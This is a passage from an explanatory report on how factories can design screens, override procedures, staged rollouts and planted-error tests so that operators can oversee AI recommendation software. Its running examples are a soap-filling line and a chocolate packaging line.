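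Other laws limit how far an employer or manufacturer can shift responsibility. Under the 1989 directive, workers' own safety duties do not reduce the employer's responsibility. German courts generally don't make employees pay their employer for damage caused by slight negligence. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If defective software injures a worker, a colleague's failure to notice the error doesn't reduce the compensation the software's maker owes, but the injured worker's own fault may. These laws don't stop a manager from quietly passing over the operator for promotion.

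No cases can settle the dispute yet, because the AI Act's oversight duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. I think an oversight duty protects workers if they have the time, evidence and authority to act on it, and is likely to harm them if it replaces an interlock. The omnibus makes the critics' concern more serious for machinery. Manufacturers will have to make high-risk systems possible to oversee, but the requirements that the Commission must carry over omit the employer's matching duty to equip the overseer. If the soap vessel boiled over, investigators should first ask why nothing had shut off the steam, and then why the operator had accepted 90 degrees.

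## How should recommendations and screens be designed for operators?

A second temperature reading on the screen would have warned the soap vessel's operator that something was wrong. Good screens can't replace interlocks, but for everyday advice about speed, weight and quality, the screen largely determines what an operator can check.

### Four mental tasks on a chocolate line

Müller, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Data in Context*, used psychological research to work out what operators need from plant data. Operators in the process industries often receive about 50 alarms an hour. Much of the data on their screens is irrelevant at any given moment, while useful data from machines earlier in the process may never reach them.

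The paper's main example is a machine that packages chocolate bars. The bars come from a moulding unit, wait in a buffer and travel along several conveyor belts. Some have hollow bottoms, so less of the bar touches the belt. These bars can turn sideways where two belts run at different speeds, and may later break against another part of the machine. The operator sees a broken bar at the packaging machine, but the problem began in the moulding unit between 20 minutes and an hour and a half earlier. Bars can also turn sideways because melted chocolate has smeared a belt and given it too much grip. A chart of the motor's current can help distinguish the two causes.

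The paper divides the operator's thinking into four tasks, and its appendix includes suggested screen messages for each. The table gives one typical mistake per task and a feature that could prevent it.

| Mental task | Typical mistake | Screen feature |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to look at | Checking for hollow bottoms only after a fault | How often hollow bottoms occur when nothing is wrong, and a reminder to check the motor current |
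| Combining information | Giving too much weight to one striking value, such as a high temperature | Temperature, time in the buffer and type of chocolate in one place, with a note of what the software could not include |
| Recognising the kind of situation | Treating an old fault as the same because the temperature and speed match | Past cases with the same underlying cause, and a warning about important differences |
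| Working out causes | Blaming the part of the machine where the damage becomes visible | The sequence of events, with the delays between them |

Some made-up figures from the appendix show why the first feature matters. In one message, hollow bottoms were present in 25% of situations with a certain fault and 18% of situations without it. If the fault occurs in 5% of situations, 100 out of 2,000 situations would involve it, 25 of them with hollow bottoms. Of the 1,900 without the fault, 342 would also have hollow bottoms. The risk of a fault is then 6.8% with hollow bottoms (25 of 367) and 4.6% without them (75 of 1,633). An operator who inspects bars only after a fault would see the 25 cases with hollow bottoms but not the 342 that occurred without a fault, and could easily conclude that hollow bottoms are the main cause.

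Software is often better than people at combining information. *Data in Context* cites an analysis of 136 studies in which formulas and algorithms were on average 10% more accurate than people. But software can only use what someone has measured, and on the chocolate line nobody can measure the temperature of the filling, which affects whether bars break. The screen should show the operator that the recommendation doesn't account for this temperature.

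For the third task, the most relevant past case may not look similar to the current one. A case with a cooler moulding unit could be relevant if the bars waited longer in the buffer and warmed up there. A case with the same temperature and speed could be misleading if the line was making dark chocolate, which tolerates more heat.

Operators also need to know the side effects of a remedy. Slowing the packaging machine reduces the damage from warm chocolate, but the bars then wait longer in the buffer and get even warmer. A screen that offers the slower speed should show this side effect.

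*Data in Context* lists more than 100 possible features. People ignore or misuse information when they get too much of it, so the paper recommends filtering by situation. The main fault screen might show the five measurements that best predict the current fault, and leave out data about the wrapping foil when the problem is on the feed conveyor. A filter can hide a reading that matters, so operators also need a quick way to see all the readings.

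These suggestions come mostly from laboratory tasks that are much simpler than running a plant, and the people who proposed the screens did not build or test them. Untested proposals are common in this field. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on designing work with AI, covers 17 papers on interfaces, and 11 of them propose frameworks without testing them. The design rules below are therefore sensible starting points, but they are not proven.

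### What the operator should see

**Screens should show the data behind a recommendation and how old the data are.** The data give the operator something to check, as the heatmaps did at Siemens. Age matters because the latest reading may describe a different product from the one in front of the operator. On the chocolate line, the latest moulding temperature belongs to bars that may not arrive for an hour, so the screen should show the temperature at which the bars now on the belt were moulded. To do this, engineers have to connect machines from different makers and match their clocks, which can be expensive. The experiments on explanations had mixed results, and there seems to be no factory experiment on showing the age of data.

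**Screens should state the conditions that the training data covered.** At the Indian steelworks, a notice that the training data did not cover the new mix of orders might have warned the operators sooner. One of the chocolate messages includes this kind of information, listing 311 measurements for milk chocolate but only 17 for caramel. The software also has to check combinations of values. The soap software, for example, might have records of cold soap and of high speeds, but none of cold soap at high speed. Engineers have to update these descriptions whenever they retrain the model. The steelworks case is good evidence that the problem occurs, but it does not show that a notice would solve it.

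**Screens should show when there is no basis for a recommendation.** A ranked list always has a top option, even when every option is poor. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) describes an audit of software that ranks possible parameter settings by expected performance. The auditors found that its interface did not clearly convey uncertainty.

Suppose the soap software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and half of the wrong ones are among the 100 made in the least familiar conditions. If it withheld those 100, the error rate in the recommendations operators see would fall from 5% to 2.8%. Operators would also lose 75 correct recommendations, and might stop consulting the software if it withheld them too often. The evidence for this rule comes from one audit and from psychological research showing that people tend to overlook missing information.

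### What the operator should be able to do

**Operators should be able to record what the sensors miss.** The software cannot account for foam, a smell or a nozzle spraying at an angle unless someone enters it. *Factory Operators’ Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* recommends that an assistant prompt operators for a missing reading, such as a pressure, when it needs one to give reliable advice. Entries should affect the recommendations immediately. If an operator reports foam and the software still recommends a higher speed, the operator will probably not bother next time. Field studies give strong evidence that sensors miss important things, but operators may not keep entering them, since several earlier reporting tools fell out of use.

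**Screens should keep official instructions apart from colleagues' tips.** The assistant in the detergent study did this by giving a separate answer for each. Two answers take longer to read than one and may contradict each other, but the contradiction can be useful, for instance when the official instruction is 20 years old and the machine has changed. *From Automation to Augmentation* cites research in which factory chatbots reduced mental effort when they showed their sources and reasoning. Less effort does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes, and the detergent study did not compare two separate answers with a merged one.

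**Rejecting a recommendation should be as easy as accepting it.** The Siemens workers had buttons to approve or reject the circuit board, so agreeing and disagreeing with the AI each took one click. If a recommendation takes effect unless the operator objects within 30 seconds, accepting is easier because it requires no action. Doing nothing should normally leave the setting as it is. Making rejection easier may also lead operators to reject more good advice. Senoner and colleagues gave all their participants the same buttons, so their experiment does not show how much the buttons mattered.

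**Allow several good methods where conditions differ.** On the soap line, a longer valve time corrects light bottles on most cold mornings, but if the longest permitted time still leaves them light, the operator has to warm the tank. The screen can offer both methods and say when each applies. Allowing several methods will make it harder for engineers to compare shifts, and a poor method could survive because someone likes it, so each method should have a stated condition and a record of its results. This rule has the weakest support. Operators in several studies said that different conditions called for different methods, but nobody measured whether those methods worked better.

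### What students and researchers designed

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had 12 people oversee an AI grading system and then design screens for that job. The participants were students and researchers in computer science and psychology, all with grading experience. In groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check the system's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. The system used o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025.

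Most participants started by regrading everything and comparing their marks with the AI's. "You still had to read everything," one complained. Later they preferred to focus on the answers that seemed most useful to check, such as those with zero or full marks or just below the pass mark. In a second session, they drew paper versions of the screens they wanted. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers. Two groups removed the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the task, because they did not want to slip back into grading.

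This would suit the soap line's camera inspection, where nobody could approve each photograph. But software that must get permission to change a valve time needs an accept button.

Like factory operators, the participants knew how to do the work that the AI had taken over. Some also felt useless or bored while checking it, as operators of a very accurate system might. But the participants had everything they needed on paper, while an operator may have to walk to the machine, listen to it or weigh a bottle. They also did the task only once, with no production target, no responsibility for equipment that could jam while they were reading, and no manager who might later ask about their overrides.

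The framework from Faas and colleagues' workshops has 12 design considerations, including feedback on what an intervention achieved, freedom to choose what to check, and contact with other overseers. They did not test whether the screens helped people find more errors. For a factory, the workshops are more useful as a method to copy with operators than as evidence of what operators want.

### Learning from overrides without learning bad habits

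In a three-month follow-up, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied eight university tutors. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. In week 9, the researchers added features based on the tutors' complaints. The tutors liked filtering the conversations and sharing interesting ones with each other. But they still doubted that their feedback made any difference, with some reason, because the researchers had used it to change the assistant only once.

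The tutors also contradicted each other, and one noticed that they had judged the same behaviour to be a problem in one conversation and the opposite in another. Nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, and Faas and colleagues point out that screen design cannot settle that question. Similarly, a factory has to decide how much extra waste it will accept to run faster before it can tell which overrides were right.

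Letting software treat every override as correct would be risky. Suppose one operator on the soap line rejects every speed increase after one o'clock, because a jam just before the two o'clock handover would mean going home late. The software could wrongly learn that soap runs best at low speed in the early afternoon.

Asking operators for a short reason when they override a recommendation helps to separate such habits from useful knowledge. They could choose from a few buttons, such as "foam", "bad caps" and "other". Some will give a false reason, so an operator and an engineer should review repeated overrides together. *Pragmatic auditing* recommends logging the settings that people choose and checking them afterwards, either by rerunning the optimisation or by asking other operators. Asking other operators is often the better check, because if the original data were wrong, rerunning the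 optimisation will probably give the same wrong answer.

The reviewers can then test a proposed change on past data. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of software that warns of a failing pump when its pressure fluctuates. An operator who thinks the warnings are too sensitive raises the threshold, then checks whether the software would still have given past warnings that proved correct. Suppose the higher threshold would have prevented 20 of 30 false alarms but also silenced 3 of 12 correct ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what a failed pump costs.

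A factory can't answer every question from past data. If maintainers replaced a pump after each warning, the records may not show which pumps would have failed. If nobody has run the soap line above 126 bottles a minute, the factory would need a small trial to find out what happens at 130.

Finally, overrides should expire. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off an automatic brake because it reacts to cars joining the motorway, and then sometimes forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the brake for a set time and signals when the brake is active again. On the soap line, an override could last until the end of the batch. If operators keep making the same override, the reviewers could turn it into a rule that lasts three months, or until someone replaces the part that made it necessary. The screen should announce when an override expires, or an operator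 may assume that it still applies. Herrmann's proposal is conceptual and untested, but forgotten settings are a familiar problem on shared machines.

The operator who overrode the recommendation should also hear what came of it, even if the answer is only "We tested this and kept the old limit." Otherwise operators may feel as the tutors did and stop giving reasons.

### The cost in time

Operators on a busy line could fairly object that all this gives them more to read and enter. If a line stops 30 times in a shift, reporting takes an hour and a half at three minutes per report, but only five minutes at ten seconds per report. The detergent assistant's suggested replies helped by using live machine data to offer a likely error code or component.

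*Factory Operators’ Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* suggests spending more time recording a fix if the problem is frequent and costly and only one operator has solved it. A single tap may be enough to record a routine jam. A factory could also delete any field that nobody has used in a decision for three months.

Operators should be able to override a recommendation without giving a reason, because requiring one makes rejecting slower than accepting. Engineers will get fewer reasons this way, but the ones they get will probably be more honest. Engineers can ask about unexplained overrides at the weekly review.

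The objection is strongest during a breakdown. *Data in Context* recommends that under time pressure the software combine more of the data itself and show a conclusion, for example that a conveyor belt may need cleaning. But the operator also has the least time then to notice if the conclusion is wrong. The message should keep at least one fact that the operator can check at a glance, such as which belt is smeared. Any report can wait until the line is running again.

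### Rewriting "Increase speed"

If the soap software shows only "Increase speed," the operator can't tell by how much, why, or whether the software has accounted for today's soap. The speed adviser in the detergent factories at least gave two numbers as a reason, but it left out foam. The table applies the rules one at a time.

| Rule | What the message gains |
|---|---|
| Data and their age | "Increase speed from 120 to 126 bottles a minute. No capper jams for 90 minutes, weights on target. Updated 10:58." |
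| Training conditions | "Based on 22 shifts with this soap at 18 to 25 degrees. Now 21 degrees." |
| No basis for advice | Below 18 degrees, a different message: "No speed advice. No records for soap this cold." |
| What the sensors miss | "Foam is not measured. Watch the first bottles after the change." |
| Instructions and tips | "Official maximum: 130. Colleague's tip, reviewed in November: soap from tank 2 foams above 123." |
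| Equal effort | Two buttons of the same size, "Try 126" and "Stay at 120". With no answer, the speed stays at 120. |
| Several good methods | When the soap comes from tank 2, the first button offers 123 instead. |

Together, these additions would be too much to read beside a running line. The first screen could be limited to this:

> **Try 126 bottles a minute instead of 120?**
> No capper jams for 90 minutes, weights on target (10:58).
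> Foam is not measured. Watch the first bottles.
> [Try 126] [Stay at 120] [Details]

The temperature range, the official maximum and the tip are under "Details". Any of them that changes the decision should appear on the first screen instead, as the tip should when the soap comes from tank 2.

The operator knows that the capper has been running well and taps "Try 126". If the advice is right, the line will fill 360 more bottles an hour. But each of the twelve nozzles now has 5.7 seconds per bottle instead of 6. The valves still need 4 of those seconds, so the machine has to move the bottles faster, which jolts them more. Within a minute, the operator sees foam in the necks. A "Back to 120" button has replaced the other two. The operator taps it, chooses "foam" as the reason and sets the foamy bottles aside. The software stops recommending higher speeds until the end of the batch.

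By the end of the week, two other operators have given the same reason. If the software learned directly from their overrides, it would now recommend 120 for this soap permanently. But at the review, one operator mentions that the soap used to run at 126 without foaming. The engineer checks the pump and finds a worn seal that is letting air into the soap. They keep the limit at 120 until maintenance replaces the seal, then try 126 again.

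## How should a factory introduce such a system and test its oversight?

The weekly review that traced the foam to a worn seal worked because the operators and the engineer already had a regular time to meet and no reason to hide anything. A factory should establish both conditions before the software gives any advice. It should also introduce the software in reversible steps, since managers in the detergent factories thought two or three bad experiences might permanently discourage operators from using it.

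The table sets out one possible order of steps for introducing the soap line's valve-time software. It is a cautious but unproven starting point, because no published factory study seems to have compared it with a faster rollout.

| Step | Evidence needed to go on | Sign to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the work on every shift | Engineers can describe how operators notice and correct light bottles, including what no sensor records | Operators don't recognise the description |
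| Choose the decision to support, with the operators | A frequent problem that operators want help with, and a result that someone can measure soon afterwards | The necessary data don't exist, or a new sensor would solve the problem without any advice |
| Run the software unseen beside the operators | Over several hundred recommendations and at least one change of product, it would have helped more often than it did harm | It does badly with one product, or the records it learned from turn out to be false |
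| Show its advice | Operators catch most planted errors and reject little good advice, and waste or stoppages fall | Operators catch fewer errors than before, or answer without checking |
| Let it make small changes within fixed limits | Shifts with and without approvals give similar results, and the interlocks work independently | The software keeps reaching its limits, or nobody can explain its changes |

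### Choosing the decision with operators

Operators can help a project team find the right problem before it picks a technology. At the toy maker LEGO, quality workers measure parts to catch production errors, but they change jobs so often that they have little time to learn each one. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers visited these workers, interviewed them and held workshops before choosing any equipment. They found that the main source of error was nearly symmetrical parts, whose orientation is hard to tell.

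The researchers then demonstrated augmented-reality glasses, projectors and ordinary displays. The workers rejected the glasses and preferred a display, which was eventually built into the surface of the measuring table. When a worker puts a part on the table, a neural network recognises the part and its position from camera images, and arrows show where to measure. This choice also helped with recognition, because a part in someone's hand was much harder for the software to recognise than one lying still.

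The researchers chose the AI methods without input from the workers. Elmqvist and colleagues argue that the system takes away no skill, because nobody could learn to tell thousands of similar parts apart. That seems right, but a worker who no longer looks up the instructions is less likely to notice when the arrows are in the wrong place. The case study doesn't report how often the software made such mistakes or whether workers caught them, and nobody evaluated the system over the long term.

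Workers could influence a model without knowing how to build one. They could label the training examples and decide whether a missed defect is worse than a false alarm and when the software should not make a recommendation. In another of the paper's cases, school students labelled sentences to train a language model, and Elmqvist and colleagues suggest that labelling is easier to take part in than designing the model.

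*From Factory Floor to ‘Collectively Intelligent’ Solutions* (Juurinen and Granroth, 2026) describes a project at a large forest-industry company in Northern Europe, where managers wanted a data platform that would show operators the whole production process in real time. Juurinen and Granroth, who worked on the project as consultants, began with workshops for central-office staff and two people from shift management. Many of the resulting ideas proved unworkable in the factories because they did not account for the heat, the noise, the layout of the lines, or the wood itself, which can dry out, break, clog a line or catch fire.

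The consultants then spent four weeks with 36 operators, interviewing them in a quiet room and watching them work. Operators later joined design workshops. They needed to air their frustrations before they were ready to work on solutions. Each workshop had one facilitator from the factory and one from outside, and software developers attended to hear the operators directly. The consultants set up a new room because the existing quiet rooms were too small or reserved for managers.

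Participation changed the platform's design and some people's jobs. Some operators later led workshops, while others built dashboards and adjusted the software's logic. But managers had decided to build a data platform before any operator was involved. The account gives no figures on output, errors or use, and its authors were judging their own project. I find their report of the early failure more convincing than that of the later success, because they had run the failed workshops themselves.

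The LEGO workers could refuse the glasses, which is a good sign that their participation was real. Managers should say at the start what operators can refuse, and whether that includes the whole system.

### Rules to agree on before the first recommendation

There is little research on who should have the authority to decide. *From Automation to Augmentation* found direct evidence on this in only 14 of the 120 papers it reviewed. The following rules therefore rest mostly on arguments and on cases from outside manufacturing.

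Any operator on the soap line should be able to reject a recommendation or stop the filler without asking, and the shift's target should then fall by the lost minutes. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly, and an operator who has to make up 12 lost minutes has a strong reason not to stop. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes similar pressure on advisers at Polish employment offices, where software sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. The advisers could formally change a category, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

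If an operator makes the agreed checks, accepts a recommendation and spoils a batch, the factory should treat this as a fault in the system. It should equally protect an operator who stops the line over a doubt that proves unfounded. If it protects only one of these choices, operators will lean towards that one. According to the EDPS, investigators should ask why the system let an error through instead of why the person failed to stop it.

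Two official overseers may also each leave the checking to the other, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they worked through a hiring example. The soap line should therefore have one named operator per shift who decides on recommendations, and one named engineer who can withdraw the software.

The factory should use override records to correct the software and not to appraise individuals, and a German works council could insist on this. Managers then can't use the records to find an operator who accepts every recommendation, but planting errors in the recommendations is a better way to check for that.

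The LEGO researchers had trouble getting time with workers because staff were scarce and busy. If 12 operators each spend an hour a week on reports, reviews and tests, the total is about a third of a full-time job. The factory should include this paid time in the software's budget from the beginning. If the expected savings can't cover it, the factory should probably drop the project.

To maintain their skills, each operator could run one shift a month with the advice switched off, and new operators could learn to set the valves by hand before they see any advice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may lose the feel for what a contract leaves out. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits older warnings about loss of skill. If the factory picks the shifts without advice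 at random, and not just on quiet days, they will also show how well the line runs without the software.

### Running the software unseen

During an unseen run, the software receives live data and stores its recommendations without showing them to operators, so its advice can't influence their decisions. Operators should still know that the software is running.

Suppose the software makes 600 recommendations in six weeks, and in 540 cases the operators do much the same on their own. The engineer and the operators review the other 60. They conclude that the software was right in 20 cases and the operators in 25. In the remaining 15 they can't tell, because nobody tried the software's setting. They also need to check a sample of the 540, since the software and the operators can make the same mistake, such as lengthening the valve time when a nozzle is clogged.

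The 25 cases in which the software was wrong show what operators will have to catch once the advice appears on the screen, and the factory can reuse them later as test questions.

An unseen run provides much less evidence about rare dangers. Even if none of the 600 recommendations was dangerous, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 200 (a rule of thumb for this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of cases). At 100 recommendations a week, that would be one dangerous recommendation every two weeks. The interlocks therefore have to be in place before operators see any advice, however well the unseen run went.

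### Testing operators with planted errors

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations put mistakes into an AI system's advice to see whether people reject them. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. The paper is a proposal, and its main example, about doctors sending emails drafted by AI, is hypothetical.

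Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. To measure this, a factory also has to give operators some of the same problems without advice. If operators overlook a clogged nozzle both with and without advice, the advice didn't cause the mistake, and they may need training or better measurements.

A simulator is the safest place for such a test, but it has to include the evidence operators would use at the machine. If it reproduces only the screen, operators can't weigh a bottle from nozzle 7, and the test will omit their most useful check.

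The alternative is to plant errors during normal production. The software shows a bad recommendation that nobody can carry out, because the "accept" button isn't connected to the controller. As soon as the operator answers, the software shows a message explaining that it was a test. The operator should be able to suspend tests during a jam or a changeover. Hunter and colleagues say that a test should be run only in a training environment if a misleading answer could do serious harm. By that rule, a factory should not plant a false temperature recommendation for a soap vessel in use.

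A test should measure the errors caught, the good advice rejected and the time taken. Suppose the factory tries two versions of a screen, each with 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 54 of 180 | 9 of 180 |
| Average time per recommendation | 40 seconds | 15 seconds |

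Version B is better overall, although a factory that counted only the catches would prefer version A. With the error rate and waste figures used earlier (50 wrong recommendations in 1,000, 60 bottles wasted by accepting a wrong one and 10 by rejecting a good one), version A would save 2,700 bottles and waste 2,850. Version B would save 2,400 and waste 475, and would take operators about four hours instead of eleven.

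Airports have long experience with planted errors. Their software adds stored images of weapons and bombs to X-ray pictures of real baggage, then tells security officers whether they spotted the fake threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that officers at one European airport caught 88% of them. However, when 51 officers rated a sample of the images, 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it. Images of loose items in trays looked unrealistic more often (65%) than images of bags (8%).

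An officer who learns to recognise clumsy test images could score well and still miss a real weapon. On the soap line, operators could just as easily tell that a recommendation to open the valves for eight seconds was a test. The software's own mistakes from the unseen run would make much better tests.

People tend to miss rare targets, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* also describes, so a test with many wrong recommendations can overstate how well operators will catch errors in production. Operators who catch 90% of errors in a test where one recommendation in ten is wrong will probably catch a smaller share when only one in a hundred is wrong.

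Planting errors regularly might help operators stay alert. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that it costs more to motivate people to check an AI system as it becomes more reliable, because nearly everything they check is correct. A few planted errors would give operators something to find, but too many would make the software look worse than it is, and operators might start rejecting good advice. Hunter and colleagues warn about this risk and about the stress of constantly expecting a trick, and they recommend talking to people after each test.

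### What 18 catches out of 20 can show

If operators catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 99%. Operators with a true catch rate of only 68% would still catch 18 or more in about one of every 40 such tests. The interval narrows to about 82% to 95% with 90 catches out of 100, and to about 85% to 94% with 180 out of 200. The difference between 18 and 16 catches in the table above could easily be due to chance.

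Even these intervals are valid only if the test errors are independent and resemble real ones. If all 20 involved clogged nozzles, the test would provide almost no evidence about whether operators notice a faulty thermometer.

Small tests are especially unreliable for comparing people. An operator who catches 15 of 20 has a confidence interval of about 51% to 91%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for a colleague who catches 18. Under EU rules, many airports require screening officers whose individual scores fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. But those scores can draw on far more cases, because the officers meet planted threats as a regular part of the job. A factory should combine the results of all its operators, use them to improve the software, screens and training, and give individual results only to the person concerned.

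A factory can't use a high acceptance rate in place of a test. EDPS cites an audit of a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Like the acceptance rates at the Indian steelworks, this figure doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones. If 5% of the soap software's recommendations are wrong, an operator who rejects exactly those has a 95% acceptance rate, but so does one who rejects one in 20 at random. In a test with 20 planted errors, the first operator would catch all of them and the second would catch about one.

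Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare tests of human oversight with checklists. A checklist can cheaply confirm that a stop button exists and that operators have had training, but it takes a test to show whether anyone notices errors. Tests require money and expertise that small firms may lack. A small factory could reasonably use a checklist for everything and test operators with planted errors only on the decisions where mistakes would do the most harm.

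### Letting the software make small changes

Before the software changes valve times itself, the factory should compare randomly chosen shifts with and without operators' approval, as described earlier. It can then let the software set valve times within the engineer's limits of 3.9 to 4.1 seconds. The software should return to advisory mode if it reaches either limit, and operators should be able to switch it to that mode at any time.

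These limits would not have revealed the clog in nozzle 7, because the software recommended adding only 0.01 seconds to the valve time. The operator should therefore weigh a bottle from each nozzle once a shift, and again whenever the software has lengthened the valve time by 0.01 seconds since the last weighing.

### When products, materials or machines change

Software that has passed all these tests can still get worse, as it did at the Indian steelworks when customers ordered different steels. Trampert, Masiak and colleagues point out in *Production-Ready End-to-End Visual Quality Inspection for Defect Detection* that inspection systems need exact calibration for each new product. Materials can vary even when the product stays the same. The trade magazine Quality Digest gives the example of asphalt roofing shingles. Their texture and colour differ between batches, so a harmless patch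 can look like a defect.

The factory should decide in advance which changes return the software to an earlier stage. For a new soap, the software could again run with its recommendations hidden from operators until it has enough records. After a change of cap supplier or a repair to the filler, an engineer could check the first day's recommendations before operators rely on them. The factory should rerun the old test cases on each new version of the software, including the 25 that an earlier version got wrong.

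Other changes, like the wear on the pump seal, happen unannounced. To notice them, someone could check 50 randomly chosen recommendations a week against an independent measurement, such as the bench scale. If 5% are normally wrong, the check should find two or three errors. It would find seven or more by chance only about once in 85 weeks, so seven is a good reason to stop showing the advice and investigate. If the true error rate had risen to 15%, the check would find at least seven in about two weeks out of three. A rise to 10% would take about a month to detect on average.

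The acceptance rate is useful as a warning. If operators who used to accept 95% of recommendations now accept 80%, either the advice has changed or they have noticed something, and the engineer should ask them why.

Langer and colleagues leave open how often an organisation should repeat its oversight tests after software updates or staff changes. A factory could start by testing after each major update, when a third of the operators are new, and at least once a year.

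Trampert and colleagues also describe AI that prompts an operator for input when its confidence is low, and does so less often as it collects examples. A sudden rise in prompts could be an early sign that a material has changed. But the software can be wrong even when its confidence is high, and it won't prompt the operator about a difference that its sensors don't register, such as a softer plastic in caps that look the same. An operator may notice the new supplier's name on the box, which is another reason to let operators record what the sensors miss.
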